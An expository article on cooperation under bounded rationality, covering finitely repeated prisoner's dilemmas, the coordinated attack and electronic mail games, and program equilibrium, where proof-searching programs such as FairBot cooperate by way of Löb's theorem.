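Rubinstein doubts that near-equilibrium explains cooperation. If players overlook a total loss of one point in a game of 100 rounds, they should also overlook it in a game of one round, and then the theory would allow cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. Measuring the tolerated loss per round avoids this difficulty, because one point is the whole gain at stake in a single game but a hundredth of a point per round in a game of 100. However, this assumes that people judge a loss relative to the length of the game, and a player who simply wants as many points as possible has no reason to do so.

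Whether these players make an error depends on why they accept the loss. Rubinstein mentions the cost of retraining the people who carry out a strategy, the time it takes to adjust, and the discomfort of breaking with convention. Halpern and Pass show that if the penalty for switching strategies is slightly larger than the margin, the near-equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and the players are doing the best they can. If there is no penalty and they still pass up the gain, their decision procedure falls slightly short of sound. The appeal to switching penalties is easy to abuse, since a large enough penalty could justify any behaviour. Halpern and Pass admit this, but reply that people do keep to strategies they know are not the best because changing them is a nuisance.

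### Who sets the limit

The players with small machines make no errors. They have no false beliefs about the game or each other, and each chooses the best machine available. Neyman therefore describes their cooperation as compatible with strict utility maximisation. The models assume that players are very good at choosing a machine. Halpern and Pass's players know how much using each machine would reduce their payoff, and working out which one is best doesn't reduce it at all. Rubinstein points out that finding the best machine can be harder than finding the best unlimited strategy. He doesn't think this is strange, since a manager may think hard about which simple instructions to give to staff who could not follow complicated ones.

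Researchers may also be the ones who limit the players' strategies. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which tit-for-tat did very well. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to the restricted set of strategies. The game Axelrod simulated had many equilibria with pure cooperation and none with pure defection.

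Players with small machines aren't reasoning badly, but extra memory can end their cooperation. Suppose that Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat in the five-round game with four states each, and that Ann secretly buys a fifth. She can now defect only in the last round, which gives her 11 points and Ben 8. If both secretly buy a state and defect in the last round, they get 9 each, instead of the 10 each they get if neither does. Each of these scores is a payoff from the original prisoner's dilemma plus 8 points. Buying the state gains a player one point whatever the other does, so each will buy it if they can get it for less than a point.

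If Ben finds out what Ann has done, he can use his four states to defect from round four on, which gives him 10 points and her 7. She would then do better to defect from round three, and cooperation would begin to unravel. But a player can gain if others know that player is limited. If everyone knew that Ben had only two states, he could not wait until round four to start defecting. Tit-for-tat would still be a best reply to Ann's plan, and he would get 8 points, 3 more than if both always defected.

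In this example, Ann gains an advantage over the two-state Ben only in the last round. Halpern and Pass describe the same outcome when using memory lowers only one player's score. The other player cooperates until the last round and then defects. Even a much larger machine may bring little advantage in a long contest. Neyman reports a theorem by the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath about repeated games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player with a large enough machine can eventually predict everything the other machine will do and take advantage of it. But the number of states this requires grows exponentially with the size of the opponent's machine, and with fewer states the extra memory makes almost no difference to the long-run score.

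## Coordinating a joint action over an unreliable channel

Two players can fail to act together even when both want to and, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither could gain by defecting on a cooperator. In the coordinated attack problem, a well-known puzzle in computer science, Ann and Ben each command half of an army, on separate hills above an enemy camp. They win if both attack, but a general who attacks alone suffers a disastrous defeat. They can communicate only by sending messengers through the camp, some of whom don't get through.

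Suppose Ann sends Ben a message that she will attack at dawn. She won't attack until she knows he got it, so he sends a confirmation. But he doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows she won't attack without it. He needs a confirmation of his confirmation, and every further message leaves its sender in the same position.

The generals seem to need common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds another level of knowledge, but no finite number of messages adds every level. Halpern and Moses prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that agents cannot attain common knowledge when communication isn't guaranteed. No procedure can then ensure that two agents always act together or not at all, unless they never act.

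### The electronic mail game

Real generals might accept a small risk of attacking alone. Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game adds probabilities and payoffs to the problem, so we can work out whether they should. The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only Ann learns which. If the enemy is weak, her computer sends a message to Ben's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives. Each message has, say, a 1 in 10 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

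The table gives the payoffs against a weak enemy in the version from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014). Against a strong enemy, any general who attacks loses 2 points and any who holds back gets 0.

| | Ben attacks | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Ann holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

The loss from a lone attack is twice the gain from a joint one. A general who knows that the enemy is weak should therefore attack only if the other general is at least 2/3 likely to attack too.

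| What happens | Messages sent by Ann | Messages sent by Ben | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy is strong | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Ann's first message gets lost | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Ben's first reply gets lost | 1 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Ann's second message gets lost | 2 | 1 | 4.05% |
| Ben's second reply gets lost | 2 | 2 | 3.645% |

The remaining probability covers longer exchanges. Ann holds back if the enemy is strong. If Ben has received no message, either the enemy is strong or Ann's first message was lost, and the first is ten times as likely (50 to 5). Even if he were certain that Ann would attack a weak enemy, he would expect 10/11 × (−2) + 1/11 × 1 = −1.73 points from attacking, so he holds back.

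Now suppose that Ann has sent one message and received no reply. The odds are 10 to 9 that her message got lost rather than Ben's reply. If her message got lost, Ben will hold back. Even if he would attack after receiving it, she would expect 10/19 × (−2) + 9/19 × 1 = −0.58 points from attacking. She therefore holds back too, although she knows that the enemy is weak.

When Ben has sent one reply and heard nothing back, the odds are again 10 to 9 that his reply got lost, in which case Ann will hold back. So he holds back too, and the same argument applies after any number of messages. A sender who gets no answer should always think it more likely that the message got lost than that the answer did, because an answer can get lost only if the message arrived. Even if only one message in a million got lost, and the computers exchanged about a million messages on average, sound generals would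 still not attack.

### Generals who stop reasoning early

Each step of this argument requires another level of certainty about the other player's rationality, as in backward induction in a long prisoner's dilemma. In depth-of-reasoning models, players take only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about the other player. In Strzalecki's main example, the rule is to attack regardless of the messages. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player. In the simplest version, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

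At level 1, Ann attacks whenever she knows that the enemy is weak. She doesn't consider that if her message got lost, Ben would think the enemy was probably strong and hold back. At level 2 she does consider this, so she holds back after one unanswered message. She attacks after sending two, because she then knows that Ben got the first, but she doesn't consider that Ben worries his reply got lost.

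| Level | Ann attacks if she has sent at least | Ben attacks if he has sent at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 message | 1 message |
| 2 | 2 messages | 1 message |
| 3 | 2 messages | 2 messages |
| 4 | 3 messages | 2 messages |
| 5 | 3 messages | 3 messages |

Players of any given level will therefore attack after enough messages, but the number needed keeps rising with their level. Strzalecki's main result is that the same number of messages can be enough for players of every level if they think that others may be well below their own level, not just one step below.

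After one unanswered message, Ann at level 2 needs a 2/3 chance that Ben will attack. He will certainly attack if her message arrived, which has a probability of 9/19. For the total to reach 2/3, there must be at least an 11/30 chance, or about 37 per cent, that he would attack even if it didn't arrive, as a level-0 player would.

Suppose that 20 per cent of people are at level 0, 40 per cent are at level 1 and the rest are higher, and that players know these proportions but ignore anyone at or above their own level. If Ann is at level 2 and has no reply from Ben, she thinks there is a 1/3 chance that he is at level 0, which is slightly too low for her to attack. But once Ben has sent one reply and heard nothing back, he thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that Ann is at level 0 or 1 and will attack even if his reply got lost. This is more than the 37 per cent he needs, so he attacks,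 whatever his level. Ann can count on this once she has his reply, so she attacks too, whatever her level.

Strzalecki shows that players with no limit on their reasoning can also take part in the joint action, provided that they make up less than a third of the population and know it. What players do depends on their beliefs about one another, and giving a player more steps of reasoning without changing those beliefs doesn't change what the player does.

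The result depends on what level-0 players do. If they never attack, nobody else does either, but the result still holds if they wait for some fixed number of messages before attacking. These models usually assume that everyone knows how level-0 players behave. *Robust Predictions under Finite Depth of Reasoning* (Murayama, 2015) gives conditions under which the predictions hold even when players are unsure of this, one of which is that players think it unlikely that others reason very deeply.

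Two players can fail to coordinate when one reasons further than the other. Suppose Ann is at level 4, Ben is at level 1, and each has sent two messages. Ben attacks, but Ann assumes that he is at level 3 and waits for a third message. He loses 2 points and she gets nothing, whereas a joint attack would have given them 1 each. If she had known how he reasoned, she would have attacked. A player who understands the other's reasoning therefore has no reason to exploit it, but one who misjudges it can leave both worse off.

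### Doubt, error and limited ability

Rational generals can also coordinate an attack if they doubt one another's rationality. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that the case against coordination wrongly assumes that the generals have common knowledge of their own rationality. He imagines a general who follows the whole argument about who knows what and replies "But so what?", because any sensible person would attack after receiving three messages.

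He supports this with a model in which Ann might be rash enough to attack after a single unanswered message. If Ben thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of this, then after one unanswered reply he puts the chance that she will attack at 15/19, and he expects 7/19 of a point from attacking. Suppose instead that both generals are sound and each is certain that the other is, but Ann thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Ben suspects her of rashness. Each general then attacks once they have sent two messages, so a doubt about what the other player believes is enough for them to cooperate, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

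Players in these models are limited to a few steps of reasoning, and at least one of them also has a false belief, because each assumes that the other takes fewer steps. Strzalecki justifies this assumption by arguing that players can't work out what someone who reasons further than they do would decide, so they have to imagine a simpler opponent.

People may also stop early by choice. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, point out that someone may be able to reason about a perfectly rational opponent but unwilling to believe she is facing one. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, likewise separate limits on ability from restrictions on belief. If Ann has good grounds for her doubt, she is making no error and may not have reached the limit of her reasoning ability. Teaching her more steps of the argument would then make no difference. Convincing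 both generals that they are both perfectly rational, and that this is common knowledge, would stop the attack.

### How people play

Strzalecki describes an experiment, reported by the economist Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the electronic mail game several times with changing partners. The number of messages was capped, which formally makes it a different game. In the early rounds very few people held back from attacking, and nobody did after six or more messages. With repetition, people waited for more and more messages, until they wanted more than the cap allowed and joint attacks became impossible. Strzalecki suggests that they may have either raised their estimate of how far others reasoned or started reasoning further themselves. Experience can therefore destroy this kind of cooperation, even though everyone is worse off without it.

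Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, argues that players' limited depth of reasoning explains the main results of coordinated attack experiments. These include the findings that players tend to attack only when a signal passes some threshold, and that they respond differently to public and private information. Standard equilibrium theory predicts these responses to information incorrectly.

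Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, compared these kinds of information in four experiments with 1,033 people. In the version that the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes, participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, a risk worth taking only if the butcher made hot dogs that day. About 10 per cent made buns when a messenger told them the day's hot dog price and they didn't know whether the butcher had heard it. In two other groups, the messenger also told the butcher, and participants knew one or two further facts about who knew what. Just under half made buns. People were more likely to make buns when a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

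A public announcement may spare people from working through the levels one at a time. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee. They asked whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". When the guards had watched the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent correctly said yes. When neither guard could see the other, 17.5 per cent wrongly said yes. That mistake could help people coordinate when they have exchanged only a few messages, but it could also lead someone to attack alone.

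Less time to think can also make people more willing to take a joint risk. In *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which hunting stag pays best if both players do it, while hunting hare is safe. Under time pressure, 62.85 per cent of players hunted stag, compared with 52.32 per cent of those with no time limit. The electronic mail argument doesn't explain this difference, because no messages could get lost in this game and two players with sound decision procedures could both hunt stag. Players with no time limit may have hunted stag less often because they had longer to worry about their partners.

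### Channels that let sound players attack

Sound players don't need full common knowledge if they can approximate it in the right way. In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced one such approximation, common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. *Beyond unison*, a paper on making music together, explains that when p is close to 1, common p-belief supports nearly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge.

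In the electronic mail game, after one unanswered message, Ann thinks there is only a 9/19 chance, or about 47 per cent, that Ben knows the enemy is weak. The same odds apply at every later stage, so however many messages arrive, the enemy's weakness is never common p-belief for any p above 9/19, well short of the 2/3 the generals need.

A different way of sending messages can solve the problem. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages get lost rarely enough. Suppose the mediator sends each general one message if the enemy is weak, and each message independently has a 1 in 10 chance of getting lost. If both generals plan to attack on receiving a message, one who receives it is 90 per cent sure that the other will attack too, and expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 points from attacking.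 They can therefore both follow this plan, and when the enemy is weak they will attack together 81 per cent of the time. Both holding back is still an equilibrium, so they also have to expect each other to follow the plan.

*Faulty Communication* shows that coordination still fails when message timing is more realistic, or when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all at once. It may also fail when players can choose whether to send messages.

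With the original payoffs, the generals could switch off the confirmations. Ann would send one message and attack, 90 per cent sure that Ben had received it. Ben would attack if he had received it, so the chance of a joint attack on a weak enemy would be 90 per cent. If Ben's computer could send one confirmation, Ann would hold back whenever it didn't arrive, and the chance would fall to 81 per cent. With a maximum of ten messages, sound generals who have common knowledge of their rationality can attack together at most 35 per cent of the time. With no maximum, they can never attack together.

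## Programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other

The generals in the coordinated attack problem can't be sure of each other because they can communicate only by messages, some of which don't arrive. Two computer programs can do better if each can read the other's code. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each program receives the other's source code, which specifies everything the other program does, and then cooperates or defects.

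In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Cooperative programs can also be in equilibrium, because if Ben switches to a program that defects, Ann's program reads the new code and can defect in response.

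### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described it in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later reproduced it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. If Ann submits CliqueBot, Ben gets 2 points by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. No program can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back.

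CliqueBot only compares two texts. It makes no prediction about the opponent, so it contains no reasoning that anyone could correct. It is also fragile. Critch (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both copies defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives another example. If one player writes a program that cooperates when the codes are equal and otherwise defects, and the other writes one that defects when the codes are different and otherwise cooperates, both programs defect because their texts differ. Players who can't agree on the exact text in advance are unlikely to write matching programs.

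Looking for other signs of cooperation in an opponent's code is risky. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament, analysing opponents' programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code they received. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs searched the opponent's code for a particular word. He thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

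### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that examines what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs because any program or proof can be coded as a number.

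FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it easily finds a proof that the program will cooperate, and defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no such proof. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. They might both cooperate, each having proved that the other will, or both defect, each having found no such proof. Both outcomes seem coherent, but only one can occur.

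Many people expect the programs to defect, because Ann's program must prove that Ben's will find a proof that Ann's will find a proof, and so on, which looks endless. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted that the search would reach its limit and the programs would defect.

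In fact, two FairBots cooperate. Critch had earlier found that mathematicians either got this wrong or reached the right answer by an invalid argument, such as that the programs cooperate because they both do better that way. FairBot's code doesn't mention payoffs, so payoffs can't explain what it does. The same argument also gives the wrong answer for a program that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Two CUPODs would also do better by cooperating, but they defect.

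### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem that settles both cases in 1955. Write □C for "the system has a proof of C", and ⊢ C for the fact that the system proves C. Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that includes Peano arithmetic:

If ⊢ □C → C, then ⊢ C.

In words, if the system can prove that C would be true if C had a proof, then it can prove C itself. Let A be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ann's. The system can prove each of these lines:

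1. □B → A, because Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ben's does.
2. □A → B, for the same reason with the players exchanged.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because anything that proves both statements proves each of them.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Line 5 shows that a proof exists, and both programs can find it, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate without being identical. They can be written in different programming languages, or use different proof systems that share enough basic principles.

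The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless task by using a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then C."

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with what Ψ says gives a proof of C. Therefore □Ψ → □C.
2. We assumed that □C → C, so □Ψ → C.
3. But this is exactly what Ψ says, so we have proved Ψ.
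4. Since Ψ now has a proof, line 2 gives us C.

Each line follows from the ones before it, so the argument is valid although it looks circular. Critch and colleagues cite the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. The patient can come to believe in the cure by the same reasoning, and the cure then works.

CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the five lines above shows that two CUPODs prove that they will both defect, and so they do. By Löb's theorem, each pair of programs reaches the outcome it searches for a proof of, which is cooperation for FairBot and defection for CUPOD. Critch and colleagues note that many readers expect CUPOD to cooperate more easily than FairBot because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt.

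### Proofs of limited length

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so a practical FairBot searches only those of at most k characters and defects if it finds no proof. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the limit k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) be the maximum proof length. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k above some number, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

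The theorem assumes that the length f(k) is computable, increases with k, and eventually exceeds some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k, which is roughly the space needed to write k down. The system must be able to express every computable function, write large numbers compactly and use abbreviations. It must also be able to verify a proof without needing a much longer one. In the version that Critch and colleagues use, the verification's length can grow only in proportion to that of the original proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) built a specific system based on Peano arithmetic and showed that a looser requirement is enough. They also proved the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

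FairBot searches proofs of up to k characters, so f(k) is k and the theorem applies. Two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. If k were ten, they would defect, because no useful proof is that short.

A low limit on proof length can make FairBot miss a chance to cooperate but can't make it exploitable, since it defects when its search fails. CUPOD instead cooperates when its search fails. Critch and colleagues point out that with a limit of ten characters, CUPOD can't write out a proof that its opponent will defect, even if the opponent always defects, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

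FairBot and CUPOD also behave differently when they meet, with FairBot defecting and CUPOD cooperating. Critch and colleagues conjectured this but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it by noticing that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CUPOD's. In their system, making the same swap in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things, and since no opponent can exploit FairBot, it must be the one that defects.

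The table shows the points each program in the left-hand column scores against each opponent when the limit on proof length is high enough. It assigns payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues proved.

| | Constant cooperator | Constant defector | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Constant defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
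| **CUPOD** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best score against FairBot is 2, and a player can get it by submitting FairBot. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium.

Specialists can also misjudge how these programs behave. Critch and colleagues set readers an exercise, marked as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They answered that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent if the limit on its proof search is high enough. In formal logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove the "if" sentence, which would make the program defect. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

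Finding the proof could take a very long time, because checking every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs tried a ready-made proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But the programmers would need to know enough about each other's programs to supply a suitable proof.

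Cooperation doesn't require certainty about the other program's move, either. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two of these programs cooperate with each other at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 90 per cent if q is 95 per cent.

### What a sound proof system prevents

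FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the opponent will then cooperate, so no opponent can exploit FairBot. This holds for any limit on the length of proofs.

Suppose Ann adds to her FairBot's system the false axiom that every program containing the comment "I cooperate" cooperates. Ben submits a program that contains the comment but always defects. Ann's program finds a one-line proof that Ben's will cooperate, so it cooperates. Ben gets 3 points and Ann gets none, and he can repeat this for as long as she keeps the axiom.

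Ann's system can also prove from Ben's code that his program defects, even though it also proves that the program cooperates. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If the limit leaves enough room to write the contradiction out, her FairBot will find a proof that any given opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate with every opponent, whether or not the opponent's code contains the comment.

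Even so, two FairBots that use this faulty system cooperate and get 2 points each. Löb's theorem doesn't require a sound proof system, and every statement has a proof in an inconsistent one. If Ann and Ben delete the false axiom, their programs still cooperate, provided the limit is high enough for the legitimate proof. In the first single game between Ann and Ben, correcting the mistake ended their cooperation, but here it only stops defectors from exploiting them.

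FairBot does not strictly need a sound proof system when every opponent is sure to finish running. Tracing such an opponent's run step by step gives a proof in Peano arithmetic of what the opponent does. A consistent system that includes the axioms of Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove anything false about what the opponent does, because that would contradict the first proof, though it may still prove falsehoods about other matters.

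Barasz and colleagues give an example of a system that is consistent but not sound. It adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A FairBot that uses this system still cooperates with a FairBot whose system instead has the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But an opponent could exploit the first FairBot in their framework, where the players are logical formulas and need not finish a computation. This opponent cooperates if and only if an endless search through the proofs of Peano arithmetic finds a contradiction. No contradiction exists, so the opponent counts as a defector. The false axiom implies that one does exist, so FairBot proves that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates with it.

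### Why a system can't prove its own soundness

If FairBot's proof system is consistent, it cannot prove that it is sound. To do so, it would have to prove □C → C for every statement C, meaning that if it has a proof of C, then C is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that proves □C → C also proves C, so it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove □C → C only when it can already prove C.

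If C is 0 = 1, then □C → C amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. So a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Critch and colleagues describe Gödel's incompleteness theorems as special cases of Löb's.

Two FairBots can still prove that they will cooperate, because line 4 of the derivation comes from their code, which makes them cooperate if they find the right proof. That line doesn't require a general assumption that whatever is provable is true. The argument that FairBot is safe does require the proof system to be sound, which the system can't prove about itself. If there is no limit on the length of proofs, Peano arithmetic can't even prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects. It would have to prove that it contains no proof of the defector's cooperation, which would amount to proving its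 own consistency, because an inconsistent system would contain such a proof.

FairBot gets only 2 points from a constant cooperator when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and compare the constant cooperator to a cold virus. The virus could make its host much sicker but doesn't, and nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends. Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a constant defector. It looks for the second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. With the stronger system, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a constant cooperator. It is also unexploitable if Peano arithmetic is sound.

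When proof length is limited, PrudentBot may fail to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that this search fails, but proving that no proof of up to k characters exists might itself take more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that if both programs have the same limit, PrudentBot will either cooperate with both FairBot and its own copy or defect against both, depending on the answer to an open question about how briefly a system can prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction.

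### Payor's shorter proof

Some people who accept the Löb argument still find it unsatisfying, because it is hard to imagine being FairBot and reasoning one's way to cooperation. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* presents a shorter route based on a lemma by James Payor. Let E be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each program now cooperates if it can prove □E → E, that is, "if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone will". If all the programs work this way, a proof of □E → E leads all of them to cooperate. The system can therefore prove □(□E → E) → E, and the rest takes six lines:

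1. E → (□E → E), because if E is true, then it is true whether or not it has a proof.
2. □E → □(□E → E), because a proof of E can be extended by line 1.
3. □(□E → E) → E, from the programs' code.
4. □E → E, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□E → E), because line 4 has just been proved.
6. E, from lines 3 and 5.

Proving Löb's theorem first and then applying it takes about 18 lines. Payor's proof needs no self-referential sentence and uses only two basic rules about provability. One is that anything proved is provably provable, and the other is that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in much weaker logics, including some in which Löb's theorem fails.

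*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains a two-player version in ordinary language. A player betrays you if there is a proof that you will cooperate and the player defects anyway. A fair player cooperates if it can prove that the opponent won't betray it. Suppose Ben's program is fair and there is a proof that Ann's program will cooperate. Then there is also a proof that Ann's program won't betray Ben's, so Ben's program cooperates. So a fair program never betrays anyone. If Ann's program is fair too, it can use this argument to prove that Ben's program won't betray it, so it cooperates.

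This new definition of fairness is equivalent to FairBot's, but proving the equivalence still requires Löb's theorem. Payor offered further constructions in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, and later added that they might be closer to using Löb's theorem than they first seemed. The lemma makes the reasoning easier to follow, but a program that cooperates when it finds a proof still depends on that proof being correct for its protection.

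### Running the opponent's program

A program could also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if two programs simply run each other and copy the result, neither ever finishes, because Ann's program runs Ben's, which runs Ann's, and so on. In 2019, Oesterheld published a solution in which each program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies that program's move.

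When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations stops with probability ε at each step, so it is certain to stop eventually. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain lasts 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the next, so both players always cooperate.

This approach uses no axioms and doesn't depend on a sound proof system. It does leave the program slightly exploitable. Against a constant defector, it cooperates 5 per cent of the time, which gives the defector an average of 1.1 points and the program 0.95. But a player who wants points won't submit a defector, because a copy of the program would get 2. More generally, if the opponent cooperates with probability c, it averages

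(1 − c) + 2[ε + (1 − ε)c] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c

When ε is below 1/2, this is highest if the opponent always cooperates, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium even when ε is well above 5 per cent. A smaller ε reduces exploitation but makes the chains longer.

Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computing than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a well-designed proof search could be quicker, because a single proof can replace the whole chain of simulations. Both methods make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Tennenholtz showed that a program equilibrium can give the players any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets at least what they could secure alone. In this game each player can secure 1 point alone, so constant defection remains an equilibrium however well the programs can read each other.

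### Whether the mathematics applies to real agents

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Their programs may need an impractically long time to find their proofs. The programs also exchange source code with perfect reliability, while people have only a slight ability to read each other's minds. Governments and companies may be closer to the model because they have written rules, but Barasz and colleagues don't think the results apply to them in any straightforward way.

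Critch and colleagues are more hopeful. Their theorems require reasoners that can represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how much effort those derivations take. They expect agents with highly general reasoning abilities to meet these requirements, even if the agents don't write formal proofs. They also imagine two institutions that inspect each other's rules and staff, each with a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will. A signed statement that both will cooperate could then be self-fulfilling even if it weren't an enforceable contract. An institution with a policy like CUPOD's might instead start to defect as it came to understand the other better.

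Inspection is the weak point, because an institution could show its partner one set of rules and act on another. The partner's conclusion would then be false, just as Ann's was when she trusted a comment in Ben's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. If each player can always replace a program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, and players don't choose programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Reading some of the opponent's code therefore helps only if the visible part limits what the opponent can do.

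Duclaux and colleagues also study intermediate cases, in which a program knows only the probability of facing each of several opponents. Their version of FairBot cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing an opponent that provably cooperates with it. A sound proof system no longer fully protects it, because its actual opponent may not be one of those that provably cooperate. In their simulations, eight kinds of program competed and the higher-scoring ones spread. When every program could read its opponent's code in full, every simulated population ended up cooperating, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

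Cooperation appeared suddenly as programs were given more information about their opponents. In one set of simulations, each program needed to be at least 80 per cent sure before it cooperated. Mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every population reached full cooperation at 48 per cent. Programs that had to be certain cooperated only when they had complete information. These exact thresholds depend on an assumption about the few match-ups whose outcomes rest on the open question about short proofs. Under the opposite assumption, enough information still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

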